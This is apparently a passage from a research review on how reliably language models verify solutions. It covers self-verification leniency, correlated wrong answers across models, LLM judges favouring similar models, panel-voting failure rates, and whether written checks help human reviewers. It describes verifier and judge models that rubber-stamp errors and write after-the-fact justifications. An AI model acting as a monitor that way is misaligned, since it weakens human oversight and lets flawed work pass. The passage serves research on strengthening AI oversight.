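Self-checking during solving could explain this even if models don't favour familiar reasoning. Qwen3 wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its solutions and the DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A solver that checks its work as it goes has already corrected many of the mistakes it can recognise. The mistakes that remain are mostly ones it cannot recognise, so a second check by the same model will miss them too.

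Some pairs labeled "cross-family" still share their pretraining, because the DeepSeek family consists of Qwen2.5 models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In ThinkPRM's physics test, ThinkPRM's base model is also related to the Qwen solver, but so is the discriminative verifier's base model.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated a model's leniency towards its own errors from its general leniency. Six fairly small models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them. The statistical analysis adjusted for verifiers that accept almost anything and for solvers whose errors are unusually convincing. The odds of a verifier accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A verifier that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would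 therefore accept 78 to 93% of its own.

One possible remedy is for the verifier to answer the question before it sees the proposed solution. When Jin and colleagues tried this with models checking their own wrong answers, the new answer matched the original error in 79.0% of cases. Hiding the solution evidently does little when the solver is the same model. Many of these errors probably come from misreading an image, so the figure may differ for a written medical or legal argument.

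### Wrong answers that different models share

A verifier from another company may still make the same errors as the solver. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected from random choice (%) |
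|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3 | 12.7 |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60.0 | 33.3 |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. But agreement was also higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even after controlling for company. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced a connection between the models.

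Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how such similarity affects judges. Their measure compares the observed agreement between two models, *c*_obs, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, *c*_exp:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

For example, two models that are each right on 80% of ten-option questions would agree 64.4% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 74% of the time, κ is 0.27.

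Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama-3.1-70B). In a separate comparison of 130 models, the researchers found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

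The clearest example outside mathematics comes from law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of its 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. If the errors were independent, the vote would have reached 95% even with models that were each right only 70% of the time. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

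Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, calculates how often an entire panel will agree on one wrong answer. With *M* models of average accuracy *a*, whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

*s*ᴹ × ∏ [((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*)], multiplied over *j* = 0, …, *M* − 1,

where *k* = 1/ρ − 1 and *s* is the probability that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. For four models with 70% accuracy and *s* = 0.9, the panel agrees on a wrong answer about 0.5% of the time if errors are independent and 8% if their correlation is 0.5. No vote can detect these errors, because there is no disagreement.

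In Liu's tests, this happened on 0.4% of MATH problems, 3.0% of GPQA Diamond questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. The last two figures are doubtful. The panel's most common answer was right on only 36.9% of GPQA Diamond questions. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in Liu's pool, got at least 130 of the 198 questions right (about 66%) in Sedoc and colleagues' test. A fault in the prompts or the marking seems likely. If the marking was wrong, some of the "shared errors" may be correct answers that all the models agreed on.

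Models can also share a mistaken view of what a verifier can check. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) gave four models 832 requirements from rules and regulations and asked whether software could check each one or whether it needed judgement. On regulatory text, the models erred in different directions, and when all four said software could check a requirement, they were right 97% of the time. On 73 requirements for an AI agent that handles credit, they erred in the same direction and were right only 83% of the time. One of these rules forbids the agent to record a customer's consent without having obtained it. The rule looks checkable with a database lookup, but the agent fills in the consent field itself, so the lookup would not show whether the customer had consented.

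Repeating the extraction did not reveal the problem. Rhodes had a model extract the relevant facts five times for each of the 20 requirements in this test, and the model was as consistent when a requirement needed judgement as when software could settle it.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found evidence that strong verifiers make different mistakes. It had models judge whether research and coding agents met written criteria. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% in research and 20.6% in coding. A second verifier could therefore catch many of the first one's errors, although the low overlap doesn't make their errors independent. If overlap means shared errors divided by all errors, two independent verifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%.

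These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, who looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Two models may rarely err on the same question but choose the same wrong answer whenever they do. When choosing a verifier, it is more useful to know how often it accepts the solver's wrong answers.

### Would a discriminative verifier have the same blind spots?

A discriminative verifier built from the same base model as a generative one starts with the same knowledge, so it could easily accept the same false claims. It always gives the same input the same score, so running it again cannot correct its errors. But training affects which knowledge a verifier uses. In the vitamin example from *ContextPRM*, only one of two verifiers built from the same Llama model rejected the false claim.

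Zhou and colleagues' full steering method provides indirect evidence that generative and discriminative verifiers miss different errors. Before the verifier writes anything, a small classifier uses the verifier's internal state to predict whether the solution is correct. The system then steers the verifier to be stricter or more lenient, or leaves it alone. This raised the share of errors that FARE-20B found on Hard2Verify from 28.5% to 37.3%, and the share of flawless solutions it accepted from 76.2% to 81.0%. The classifier works much like a discriminative verifier, so the internal state probably contained information that the written check did not use. But the steering also contributed to the gains, and Zhou and colleagues do not list which errors the classifier would catch alone.

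No published study seems to have directly compared which errors generative and discriminative verifiers miss. Liu tested ThinkPRM and three other trained verifiers on the same solutions, but compared only how often each selected the right answer, and the verifiers had different base models.

Lee and colleagues could make this comparison with their MMLU-Pro verifiers by setting each verifier's threshold to accept 90% of correct solutions, then counting the wrong solutions that both designs accept. If each design accepts 30% of the wrong solutions and their errors are independent, both will accept 9%. A higher figure could simply mean that some errors are hard for any verifier, so the researchers would also need to pair a discriminative verifier built from Qwen with a generative one built from Llama, and the reverse. If pairs with the same base model have more false acceptances in common than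 mixed pairs, the base model is a likely source of the shared errors.

### Written checks as evidence for a human reader

A written check gives a human reader claims to test, which a score does not. In the streaming example, anyone can confirm the corrected price of the bundle. The error is real whether or not the text reflects how the model reached its verdict. A written check is less useful when the verifier accepts a step, because it may only restate the step and call it correct, which gives the reader nothing new to examine.

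Zhou and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted a step, it often repeated the solver's calculation instead of doing its own. When it wrongly rejected a step, it often presented quibbles about style as errors in reasoning. They also found that steering the model just before it wrote a paragraph changed both the verdict and the explanation, and they suggest that the model often leans towards a verdict before it writes a justification.

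The steering experiments show that the model's state before a paragraph can influence the verdict, but they don't rule out that the text does too. The GenPRM and StepWiser results show that writing an analysis can improve a verifier's overall accuracy, even if many of its mistaken checks are justifications after the fact.

Human readers may also miss the same errors as the verifier. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed flawed reasoning to people and to models, and both had most trouble noticing when something was missing. A missing premise is harder to spot than a contradiction because nothing on the page points to it. If a legal solution never establishes that a limitation period applies, and the written check doesn't mention this either, a reader could easily overlook the gap. A fluent check that wrongly confirms that heparin blocks vitamin K might even make a reader more confident in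 the wrong treatment.

A direct test would give doctors or lawyers the same solutions with no verifier, with a score alone, or with a score and a written check, and count the errors they find. Cases where the verifier is wrong would be the most informative, because the written check could either expose the mistake or make it more convincing.
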